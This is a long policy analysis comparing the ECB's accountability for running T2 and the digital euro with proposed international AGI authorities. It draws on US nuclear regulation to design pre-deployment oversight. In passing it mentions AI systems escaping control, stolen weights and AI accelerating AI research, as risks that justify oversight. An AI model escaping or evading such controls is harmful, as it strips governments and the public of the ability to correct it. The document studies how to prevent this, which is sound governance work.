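The most important of these systems is T2, which settles large payments between banks. If a customer of one bank buys a house from a customer of another, T2 can move the payment from the first bank's account at the central bank to the second's. It handles well over a trillion euros on an average day. The central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain provide the technology on the Eurosystem's behalf, and the Governing Council has the final say over the system.

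T2 must meet the ECB's own 2014 regulation on systemically important payment systems. The same rules apply to private systems such as EURO1, which is run by a bank-owned company and competes with T2 for some payments. The ECB's overseers work separately from the staff who run T2, but both groups ultimately answer to the same decision-makers. The ECB can order an operator to correct failings and can fine it. A fine on a private company costs its owners money, whereas a fine on T2 would move money from one part of the Eurosystem to another.

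On 27 February 2025, T2 broke down for much of the day, as did T2S, the Eurosystem's platform for settling securities trades. Some people received their wages or benefits late. The ECB at first misdiagnosed the failure, then traced it to defective hardware. Under its regulation, the ECB expects operators to plan for critical systems to resume within two hours, and T2 took far longer. A private operator would have had to explain this to an outside authority, but here the ECB, as overseer, had to judge an explanation from the Eurosystem, of which it is part.

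The ECB promised to review what had happened. After T2's predecessor, TARGET2, failed for about ten hours in October 2020, the ECB had hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine that year's incidents and published the findings in July 2021. Deloitte found weaknesses in areas such as testing the backup arrangements and managing technical changes, and the Eurosystem accepted its recommendations.

An outside reviewer improves on self-assessment because it can say things that colleagues would rather not. But the ECB chose the reviewer, set its terms and decided what to publish. No standing outside body regularly inspects T2 as the ECB inspects a private system. The European Court of Auditors could examine how efficiently the ECB manages T2, but only within the same narrow mandate that caused the disputes over supervision.

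Parliament's scrutiny of T2 falls under the central banking track. MEPs can write letters and question members of the Executive Board, but they have no record of the meetings at which the overseers discuss T2 and no say in who leads the overseers. After the 2025 outage, several MEPs asked whether an institution that had trouble running T2 should also run a digital currency for the public.

### The digital euro

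A digital euro would be electronic central bank money that people could use in shops and online, alongside cash. Banks and other payment firms would distribute it. The ECB would issue it, run the central system with the national central banks, and write the rulebook for the firms involved, many of which it supervises as banks.

The ECB's roles as issuer of the digital euro and as banking supervisor conflict. It wants people to use the digital euro, but it also has to worry about money leaving the deposits that banks rely on for lending. If 100 million people each moved €3,000 into digital euros, banks would lose €300 billion in deposits. The limit on how much each person may hold therefore affects both banking stability and the success of the digital euro.

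Parliament has followed the digital euro more closely than any other ECB project. It held ten public exchanges with the ECB on the subject between October 2020 and July 2024, the first of them before the Governing Council formally launched the project in July 2021. Dreher and colleagues describe these as the first regular series of hearings on a single subject. At the start, MEPs often asked how a digital euro would affect banks and existing payment services. As the plans took shape, their questions became more specific and dealt more with design, distribution and cost. The ECB also sent ECON its progress reports and held technical seminars for Parliament's staff.

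In the exchange of 29 September 2022, MEPs spent all their questions on the ECB's choice of companies to build prototypes. The ECB had announced the list, which included Amazon, two weeks earlier. MEPs' questions in ordinary hearings on supervision are usually scattered, but here they could question the ECB about its own public decision, which they needed no technical knowledge to criticise.

The exchanges have continued in the current term, and Cipollone (2026), in *The digital euro*, updated ECON on the technical preparations on 24 March 2026. No agreement obliged the ECB to start the series or to discuss design choices with MEPs before the Governing Council approved them. But the ECB can't issue a digital euro for general use without a law adopted jointly by Parliament and the Council, so it has good reason to keep MEPs informed. There has been no comparable series of hearings on T2, which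 the ECB could run without a new law.

The Commission proposed the digital euro law in June 2023, and Parliament took three years to settle its position. ECON voted on 23 June 2026. The vote was 43 to 14, with one abstention, according to Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation*. The European Parliament's press release *Digital euro* (2026), published the same day as the vote, stresses privacy and less reliance on payment providers from outside the EU.

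A second European Parliament release, *Digital euro* (2026), records that the plenary backed negotiations with the Council on 9 July. Bonini's *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (2026) reported that MEPs had rejected objections from two groups on the right, the European Conservatives and Reformists and Patriots for Europe, and that talks would open on 13 July.

Under ECON's text, the Commission would set the maximum digital euro holding on the ECB's recommendation and review it at least every two years, Europe Sun reports. Companies could not keep digital euros for more than 24 hours, and holdings would earn no interest. Giving the Commission the decision on the limit would separate the body that runs the currency from the body that decides how far it may compete with bank deposits. The ECB could object that the limit affects financial stability and monetary policy, where it has the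 expertise and the Treaty protects it from political instructions. ECON's version would still use some of that expertise, because the Commission would act on the ECB's recommendation.

The talks were still going on when Piero Cipollone, the Executive Board member in charge of the digital euro, urged lawmakers on 10 November to finish by the end of the year (EconoTimes, *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules*, 2026). If they adopt the law in time, the ECB could issue the currency in 2029. On 11 November an ECB official cited the Commission's pledge to secure an agreement by the end of 2026 and said Christine Lagarde's early departure as President would not delay the project (Euronews, *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says*, 2026).

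The ECB is preparing for a digital euro without waiting for the law. Basis Desk's *ECB Sets 2027 Digital Euro Pilot in Progress Report* (2026) summarises the ECB's *Digital euro progress report* (2026) of 2 December. The ECB plans a pilot in the second half of 2027 with 19 national central banks and 36 payment providers, and has updated its interim rulebook for the scheme.

Several bodies would check parts of the finished system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, would oversee the ECB's handling of personal data. The Court of Auditors could examine efficiency, and the Commission's proposal requires the ECB to report regularly once the law is in force. But if the system broke down, as T2 did in 2025, the Eurosystem's own overseers would again judge the operator. MEPs who want an independent review after a serious outage, or a right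 to read it, would do best to write that into the law now, because the ECB will need much less from them once they have voted.

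## How an AGI authority that regulates and operates differs from the ECB

An AGI authority that regulated developers and also ran its own AI would have to assess its own systems, as the Eurosystem does with its T2 payment system. No such authority exists. Proposals for one come from researchers and campaigners, but the governments now calling for international rules on AI want something more limited.

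### Plans for a body that builds AI and shuts out rivals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Developers create such AI in training runs, in which large numbers of chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Member countries would ban training runs elsewhere that used more than a set amount of computing power, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Cloud-computing companies would have to block larger runs, and governments would check one another's enforcement.

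MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models that were only as capable as existing ones. If that worked, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If it didn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The paper leaves aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

National governments would do most of the enforcing, but under the proposal MAGIC would also lower the computing limit over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. MAGIC would then help set the limit that keeps rivals out while running the only laboratory exempt from it.

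In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill set out a more detailed plan in a note published by Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The note draws on Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Countries founded Intelsat as an international organisation to own a global satellite network. The 2025 report recommends it as a better model than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, on the grounds that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

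The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI for the project, and would stop training the most advanced models outside it. Countries that stayed out but stopped such training would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity. Countries that did neither would lose AI-related trade.

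The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to take most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to win over at least five of the other eight founders. Major decisions would include deploying a system, releasing its weights and choosing the goals and values that developers train it to follow.

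MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong and does not plan to take the work further. He also worries that the project could be slow, make bad decisions and concentrate power. The plan is still useful here because it is concrete enough to compare with the ECB's rules.

### Plans that separate the two roles or drop one

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggests dividing the work among several bodies. A council would take the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory would do research, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes. Only the joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures. This split is cleaner than the ECB's, but if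 the council directed both the agency and the laboratory, they would still answer to one body, as the ECB's two functions do to the Governing Council.

Other plans would not give the authority its own laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause dangerous development. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The body would monitor developers, ban large training runs and restrict research, though Scher concedes that compliance would be hard to verify.

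*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, aims first to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then to build stable international institutions, and only then to concentrate on powerful AI under human control. Miotti, one of MAGIC's proposers, has also been campaigning for a ban, and in September urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). A body that only enforced a ban would need an overseer, but because it would have one function, nobody would have to choose between one set of oversight rules and two.

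### What the UN and the UK called for in November 2026

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

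A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on four "guardrails", which he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

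Both calls are about policing developers. Neither list includes a shared laboratory or a new international body with the power to stop a training run. The proposal closest to public operation of AI came from participants at the UN summit in Barbados, who wanted regional pools of chips to give poorer countries basic computing power.

Existing AI governance is weaker. The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts (UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*), and in July it held a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which did not aim to produce a treaty (GDN Online). In September, Donald Trump and a group of technology executives reached an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)).

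### Which job resembles which

Regulating AI developers would be much like supervising banks. The authority would deal with individual companies, read their confidential files and sometimes forbid what they most wanted to do. Its decisions would cost particular shareholders money, so the companies would need a court or tribunal to appeal to.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two limits for training runs. Runs above the lower limit would face close monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by national authorities, roughly as banks do under ECB supervision. Countries would prohibit runs above the higher limit by default. Enforcing that ban would be closer to arms control than to bank supervision, because inspectors would be looking for a prohibited activity.

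The balance among countries would also differ. No country is home to most of the banks that the ECB supervises, and each national supervisor has one vote. There are far fewer leading AI developers, and many are American. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold a majority of the votes and also have the most to gain from lenient treatment of those companies.

Running AI systems resembles setting interest rates only in that the institution acts itself instead of supervising others. The ECB announces a rate decision the same day and can reverse it at a later meeting. The authority would run its systems largely in secret. It could not recall stolen model weights or count on regaining control of a system that had escaped. The T2 payment system and the digital euro are closer parallels because they can break down, but engineers can restart a payment system.

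### Does the case for lighter oversight carry over?

Monetary policy has a measurable target, faces a well-understood political temptation and is governed by a treaty that is hard to change. These are arguments for leaving the ECB's monetary track unchanged, but they apply poorly to an authority's own AI.

The clearest mismatch is that an AGI authority would have no target as easy to check as the ECB's 2% inflation target. Forethought's draft treaty would require AGI to be "safe", "secure" and "beneficial", and it defines safety partly as developers having tested their models extensively to minimise the risk of losing control. An overseer could confirm that the tests took place without learning whether they had caught the important problems. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations"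 and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Overseers could measure how capable the AI was becoming, but using that measure as the target would reward the laboratory for hurrying.

Governments face a political temptation over AI that resembles the one over interest rates. A government that rushes AI gets the economic or military advantage first, while the harm may come later or fall on someone else. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a "safety tax", meaning safer designs are slower to develop and less commercially attractive, so competition favours unsafe ones. This is a real argument for taking some decisions away from politicians.

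But independence works for interest rates because the officials who set them have little to gain from a boom. The authority's scientists would want their project to succeed, and in Forethought's plan its member governments would also be investors expecting a return. Moving decisions to the authority would therefore not remove the temptation.

Independence for experts also makes more sense when the question is largely technical. Choosing the values an AGI should follow is not a technical question, and Forethought's plan reflects this by reserving the choice for a two-thirds vote of governments. Other decisions are only partly technical. Engineers can judge whether a test has found a dangerous flaw, but how much risk to accept in return for a new medicine is not an engineering question.

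The treaty argument fails almost completely for an AGI authority. The ECB's monetary rules were already fixed by treaty in 2013, but governments founding an AGI authority would write the rules for regulation and operation at the same time and could attach any oversight they liked to either.

Members would have to get an AGI authority's accountability rules right early. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and members would settle the permanent one within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This second negotiation is an advantage over the ECB's founding treaty, which sets no date for reviewing the bank's accountability. But if the deadline ran from the arrival of AGI, members could end up renegotiating the rules when the states and companies in control of the project had become much more powerful, and the others had less to bargain with.

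### A regulator with its own laboratory

The ECB does not own the banks it supervises, so it earns no profit if it sets a capital requirement too low. An AGI authority would decide whether its own next training run was safe enough to start, and the people deciding might have spent years preparing for it.

MAGIC could also hurt its rivals in the name of safety. Each time it lowered the computing limit in response to better algorithms, it would also widen its own monopoly, and outsiders could not easily tell which reason had mattered more. A monopoly would also deprive overseers of comparisons. Supervisors often notice that a bank is in trouble because its figures differ from those of similar banks, but the only legal laboratory would have no peers. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising safety research could limit innovation and say MAGIC might instead consist of fewer than ten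 coordinated laboratories. That would allow some comparison, though all of them would belong to the same organisation.

Forethought's plan separates the two roles more, because private contractors would build the AGI. The authority could inspect a contractor, withhold payment or hire another. This would be difficult if only one or two companies in the world could do the work, and any delay the authority ordered would set back its own schedule and reduce its members' returns.

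*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal protections, including special auditors in addition to the usual government oversight and a risk team, separate from the people managing the risks, that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. These would help in the same way as the ECB's separate reporting lines, but the auditors and risk analysts would still work for the project's leaders. The paper also calls for plans against "internal power grabs", when employees would be least able to restrain those leaders.

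### The more dangerous half

The European Parliament has stronger rights over the ECB's supervision of banks than over its monetary policy. If an AGI authority copied this model, its overseers would learn much more about its inspections of outside companies than about its own systems.

Under a working ban, though, the authority would have the world's most capable AI, and everyone else would be limited to weaker models. The gap would grow if the project advanced as Forethought's plan intends, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, eventually leading to superintelligence. Overseers would then have the fewest rights over the work in which a mistake could do the most damage.

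This depends on the ban working. If a government or company trained a powerful model in secret, that model could be more dangerous than the authority's, because nobody would be checking it. Weak policing would be a serious failure too, so the argument gives no reason to relax oversight of it, only a reason not to assume that the authority's operation of its own model needs less oversight.

### No elected world parliament

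No international body combines direct election with the bargaining power that the European Parliament used in 2013. The UN General Assembly is made up of governments, and its resolutions generally do not bind them.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) wrote in *Taking control* that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of advanced AI. Under their proposal, "world leaders and AI experts" would first determine whether an innovation was safe and beneficial. Only some of those leaders would be elected, and neither they nor the experts would resemble a parliament questioning an institution it does not run.

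In Forethought's plan, the board would consist of representatives of countries with more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control. His concern about feasibility is reasonable, but under this plan the overseers would also be the owners, so a government that asked hard questions about safety would put its own investment at risk.

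National parliaments could do part of the job. Burnham presented his guardrails to a committee of MPs, and the same committee could ask a British prime minister to defend a vote on the authority's board. Germany's constitutional court values this kind of chain from voters to a parliament to a minister. It would work best in the United States, whose vote would usually decide the outcome, while a Dutch or Korean minister could truthfully answer that the government had voted against the decision and lost.

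People in countries outside the founding group would have even less say. Speaking in Barbados, Guterres pointed out that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said this had to be a condition of buying them. A kill switch would protect Barbados as a customer, but it would not let the country question how the developer, or an AGI authority, built the system.

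*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could be more representative than the founders' board and would have no investment to protect. But it would have less leverage than MEPs, who obtained their rights because governments needed their votes. The assembly would have only the powers that governments chose to write into the treaty.

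The countries with bargaining power would probably use it for their own benefit. Forethought's plan lists threats that other countries could make to bring the United States into the project, such as refusing to supply the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands could use this leverage as Parliament used its own in 2013, but it would be more likely to ask for a seat and a share of the profits than for public hearings.

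### A wider knowledge gap

MEPs know much less than the ECB about individual banks, but the ECB does understand how banks work. An AGI authority might not fully understand its own systems. Hausenloy and colleagues justify MAGIC partly by arguing that nobody understands the internal computations of today's models, and that some of a model's abilities become evident only after millions of people have used it. The authority's officials might therefore not know the answers to their overseers' questions.

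The gap may widen if an AGI authority uses AI to build its next models, as AI companies already do. In a letter that Burnham quoted to MPs, the AI Security Institute warned that AI could become more powerful faster than people learn to supervise it, though it was highly uncertain about this. If AI did much of the authority's development work, its staff could lose track of how their own system was built, and a committee that met them a few times a year would know even less.

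ECON can ask a panel of banking specialists for advice, which partly makes up for MEPs' lack of expertise. MAGIC would try to attract the best researchers, make them sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and bar them from similar AI projects after they left. These rules have a clear security purpose, but they would leave overseers few people to consult who knew the field and were free to speak.

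The same difficulty already exists with private companies. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A government can in principle pass a law requiring a company to disclose information, but an international authority would answer to many governments, which would have to agree before they could demand anything.

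### Why an authority might need protection from its overseers

There is a good case for insulating the safety staff somewhat, mainly because of who would oversee them. If the members of Forethought's project could give the staff orders, those orders would often come from Washington, perhaps when a rival country seemed close to catching up. The ECB's ban on taking instructions exists to guard against this kind of pressure. Scientists who could refuse to approve a system without fear of dismissal would protect the other members as well as the public.

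This supports independence more strongly for decisions to stop than for decisions to go ahead. If a safety official wrongly halts a project, its members lose time and money, but wrongly approving a system may cause irreversible harm, so there would be little reason to protect approvals from challenge.

Forethought's plan relies on physical means to limit the dominant state. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders. A separate proposal, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, would go further by giving every participating country significant capabilities to halt dangerous AI development anywhere. These powers do not require a parliament or a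 detailed understanding of the system. But a government could also threaten to use them in an unrelated dispute, and having a switch does not establish whether the AI is safe.

Secrecy also has a stronger justification here than in banking. Most bank secrets lose their value within a few years, but a dangerous technique could stay dangerous for much longer. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a way to get the same abilities out of a smaller model. MAGIC might invent it for safety reasons, but anyone who applied it to the largest existing models could make them far more capable. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member countries. Each additional overseer who saw this research would be another target for spies, and Forethought lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of involving more countries.

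The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. But that secrecy worked better against the project's overseers than against spies. Most members of Congress did not know about the bomb they were funding, while Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project and received detailed information about the design.

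Overseers would not need most of the information a thief would want, such as weights and training methods. A committee can judge whether the authority followed its own safety rules as long as it has the test results, the dissenting opinions and the reasons for going ahead. Some test results would be sensitive, for example if they showed how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That would justify showing them only to a small group of cleared overseers, much like the five ECON leaders who may attend the formal confidential meetings with the Chair, but it would not justify withholding the votes on whether to start a training run.

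## Designing oversight for an AGI authority, step by step

No AGI authority exists, so any design for overseeing one is an inference. The evidence comes mostly from the ECB's record and, on the separation of functions, from the history of American nuclear regulation.

Suppose the authority has an operating arm that builds and runs AI models, a safety board that judges both private developers' models and the authority's own, and a council of member governments above both. An oversight committee plays the role that ECON plays for ECB Banking Supervision. The operating arm now wants to deploy its next model.

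### One deployment on the ECB's timetable

If the authority copied the ECB's supervision rules, the safety board would write a complete draft approving the launch and send it to the council. The draft would take effect after ten working days unless the council objected. Like MEPs, the committee would not see the draft first.

The model would go live two weeks after the board finished its draft. A committee member who wrote to the board that day could wait five weeks for an answer. The authority would have no deadline for sending the record of the board's meeting, and the next ordinary hearing could be almost six months away.

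AI would keep improving in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this with the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

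| Step under the ECB's rules | Time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Objection in an emergency | 48 hours | About 1% |
| Ordinary objection period | 10 working days | About 9% |
| Written answer | 5 weeks | About 25% |
| Gap between ordinary hearings | About 6 months | About 3.2 times |
| Gap between annual reports | 12 months | About 10 times |

If the best models could handle ten-hour tasks at launch, the best ones at the next hearing could handle tasks of about 32 hours. The deployed model would not have changed, but the operating arm might already have replaced it, in which case members would be asking about a system no longer in use.

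The growth rate is fairly solid. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for more uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which puts six-month growth between about 2.9 and 3.6 times. The horizons themselves are much less certain, but this calculation uses only the rate.

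Time horizons don't measure danger, however, so a horizon three times as long does not make a model three times as risky. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

The authority's progress might also differ from the public trend. A single cautious laboratory with no rivals could move more slowly, or faster if its models did much of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that found capabilities at the AI company Anthropic advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

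### Controls that have to come before the decision

A late hearing is tolerable when the institution can undo its mistake, which an AGI authority often could not. Four controls would therefore have to come before the launch:

1. **A positive vote.** The council should have to vote for a launch, with each member's vote on record. The non-objection procedure would still suit the safety board's refusals, which could stand unless the council objected in writing.
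2. **Files and answers in advance.** The committee's security-cleared members should get the test results, the staff's objections and the board's reasons at least five weeks before the launch. The ECB's deadline for written answers would then expire before the model went live.
3. **Stopping conditions.** The board should publish, as far as security allows, the results or incidents that would oblige staff to withdraw the model without waiting for a vote.
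4. **A check before training.** The operating arm should need approval to start a large training run as well as to deploy the result.

American nuclear licensing shows why the fourth control matters. A power company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, but the regulator did not require complete plans until the second stage, when the company had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated a 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, warned that this could make regulators reluctant to order major changes. An authority that had spent billions of its own money on a training run would face the same pressure not to order changes.

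On METR's trend, models' time horizons grow by about a quarter in five weeks, so a government that fears a secret rival will call a five-week delay reckless. The disagreement is mainly about whether the ban on outside development works. If it does, the delay costs the members some revenue. If it doesn't, the delay might let a less careful developer get ahead, though the council could respond by approving the training run earlier. The ECB's 48-hour emergency period should apply only to stopping a model, because an emergency procedure for launches would soon become the normal one.

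Hearings, annual reports and audits can stay after the decision. They would show whether the earlier checks worked and who should keep their job.

### Appointing the people in charge

The ECB controls the selection of its Supervisory Board's Chair, from setting the criteria to nominating the candidate. An AGI authority has more reason than the ECB to keep that power away from insiders, because otherwise the head of its safety board would judge the work of colleagues who helped choose her.

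An outside panel with nobody from the operating arm on it seems a better choice than governments to draw up the list, because governments would bargain over the post in exchange for others. The panel could send three names to the committee, which would elect one. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, already elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights from lists of three that governments submit, and it has sent back lists it found inadequate.

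An elected safety chief would have to court politicians, which is the ECB's best argument for choosing its supervisory chair itself. A single term reduces the problem because she would not need to campaign for reelection. The authority should copy that rule and bar her from joining the operating arm afterwards. The agreement between the European Parliament and the ECB is a modest precedent, since it requires the ECB's code of conduct to address conflicts of interest and the separation of monetary policy and supervision. ECON can ask in writing how the ECB is applying the code.

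The committee's vote should also cover the head of the operating arm, although MEPs have no such vote over the people who set interest rates. The rules for removing the safety chief and the head of the operating arm could deliberately differ. The safety chief should have the same protection as the ECB Chair against dismissal for unpopular decisions, while the committee should be able to start removal proceedings against the head of the operating arm.

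The appointment process would be failing if shortlists contained one serious candidate and two included only to fill the list, or if most safety chiefs came from the operating arm. Outsiders can easily check for both, even when the reasons for a choice are secret.

### Questioning them

The ECB's deadline for written answers and its practice of publishing letters are worth copying. The digital euro hearings, which followed the project as it developed, are a better model than the ECB's calendar of fixed dates. For an AGI authority, each large training run and each deployment should trigger its own hearing, with both of the authority's heads present so that neither can refer a question to the other.

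These hearings would take scientists away from their work, and a public session might reveal to a rival what the authority was about to launch. The committee could hold the technical part in private and question the heads in public on a summary, but the committee should still choose the subject.

The agreement on ECB supervision required the ECB, while it was preparing to take over, to report to Parliament every quarter on its progress, the obstacles it met and the concrete steps it was taking to separate supervision from monetary policy. Yearly reports replaced these once the system was running. An AGI authority should also report quarterly between decisions, but permanently, because its work would keep changing and its start-up phase would never really end. On METR's trend, AI time horizons would grow by almost 80% even in three months.

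To measure whether the questioning works, the committee's staff could sort the authority's replies every year, as Akbik did with the ECB's, and publish the share that dealt with the substance of the question. A fall in that share would be a warning, as would a rise in questions about matters outside the authority's control.

### Getting the records

An overseer judging a deployment needs the documents that existed before the vote. A summary written afterwards, like the record ECON receives, tends to make the decision look more settled than it was.

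A recent request from US lawmakers shows what to ask for. In September the two most senior opposition members on Congress's subcommittees for energy spending wrote to the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about its plan to rewrite its safety rules. They asked for all formal staff objections with management's replies, the letters of the NRC's independent advisers and the commissioners' vote sheets (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They also asked what would make the NRC restore a rule it had dropped, and set a deadline of 15 days.

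An AGI authority's overseers should have a right to receive these documents on a fixed date before each decision. Opposition members can ask, but they usually can't compel an answer.

Supervisors would object that staff write less candidly when politicians will read the result. That is plausible, but nobody has good evidence on how large the effect would be. The committee could receive staff objections without names, and the file could omit model weights and training methods. The security-cleared members should also be free to tell the full committee whether they were satisfied, which ECON's leaders are not allowed to do after a formal confidential meeting.

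Years of records without a dissent would be a bad sign in a field where experts disagree so much. It would be worse if members learned about a problem from a newspaper, as MEPs did with Deutsche Bank's stress test.

### Imposing consequences

The options are to leave the committee as powerless over launches as MEPs are over supervisory decisions, to give it a veto, or to let it impose a delay.

Giving the committee a veto would make politicians responsible for technical judgments they can't make well, and a country with enough votes on the committee could use the veto to extract concessions. But if the committee had no power at all, its members could read the files in advance without being able to affect the decision. A delay is a reasonable compromise. The committee could send a decision back once, for 30 days, and the council would then have to vote again and publish its reasons as far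 as security allowed. The committee should not be able to overturn a refusal by the safety board.

The authority would also need a court that hears complaints that it has been too lenient. Private developers would challenge its refusals, as banks challenge the ECB's strict decisions, but no one would challenge the approvals it gave itself. The treaty could give the committee, or a body of inspectors, the right to bring those cases.

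If the committee never used its power to delay even though inspectors kept objecting, the power would have no practical effect. Frequent delays that coincided with trade disputes would suggest that the committee was using the power to serve trade interests.

### What happened when America split its nuclear agency

The ECB handles both monetary policy and banking supervision, so its record can't show what full separation would achieve. American nuclear power offers an example. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety, while continuing to make nuclear weapons. In a short history of the AEC, its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" and says the priority the AEC gave to weapons and promotion gradually damaged its credibility on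 safety.

By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Our History*. That year Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had done both. In January 1975 the NRC took over regulation with about 1,970 of the AEC's staff. Some 6,320 others went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

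The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report on the Senate's version of the bill, describes the conflict between development and regulation inside the Atomic Energy Commission. Development exceeded regulation "many times over" in money, staff and facilities, so the commissioners left daily regulation to a director and spent their time on new technology. An AGI authority's council could easily do the same, since new models are more exciting than inspection reports.

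The senators also thought that moving staff to a separate regulator would not be enough. The administration's bill would have left the regulator to rely on the development agency's researchers or outside contractors for safety research. The committee wanted it to have its own research staff, with guaranteed access to the developer's information and laboratories. The committee also extended licensing to some of the government's own demonstration reactors, but only where they would lead to commercial use. An exemption for research would leave a serious gap in an AGI authority's oversight, because a model can be dangerous in the laboratory before anyone sells it.

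The new regulator, the NRC, did badly in its first big test, the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. About half of a reactor's core melted, though without a major release of dangerous radiation. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Shortly before the accident, the plant's main inspector had completed an inspection by reviewing company records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. Another inspector had spent about five months trying to get his superiors to take up the problem of operators shutting off emergency cooling, as had happened at an Ohio plant in 1977. He reached two commissioners a week before the accident.

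The NRC then put more emphasis on training reactor operators and on small failures that can grow into severe accidents. The watchdog group POGO still accused it, in the report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, of letting significant safety problems fester for nearly twenty years.

*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts how both agencies survived efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. Their separation is now under pressure. An executive order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has argued that rising demand for electricity requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support licence applications with test data from the energy and defence departments'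 demonstration reactors, Newsroom America reports. Reusing good data saves time and is not unsafe in itself, but it makes the regulator more dependent on evidence from the departments that promote the technology.

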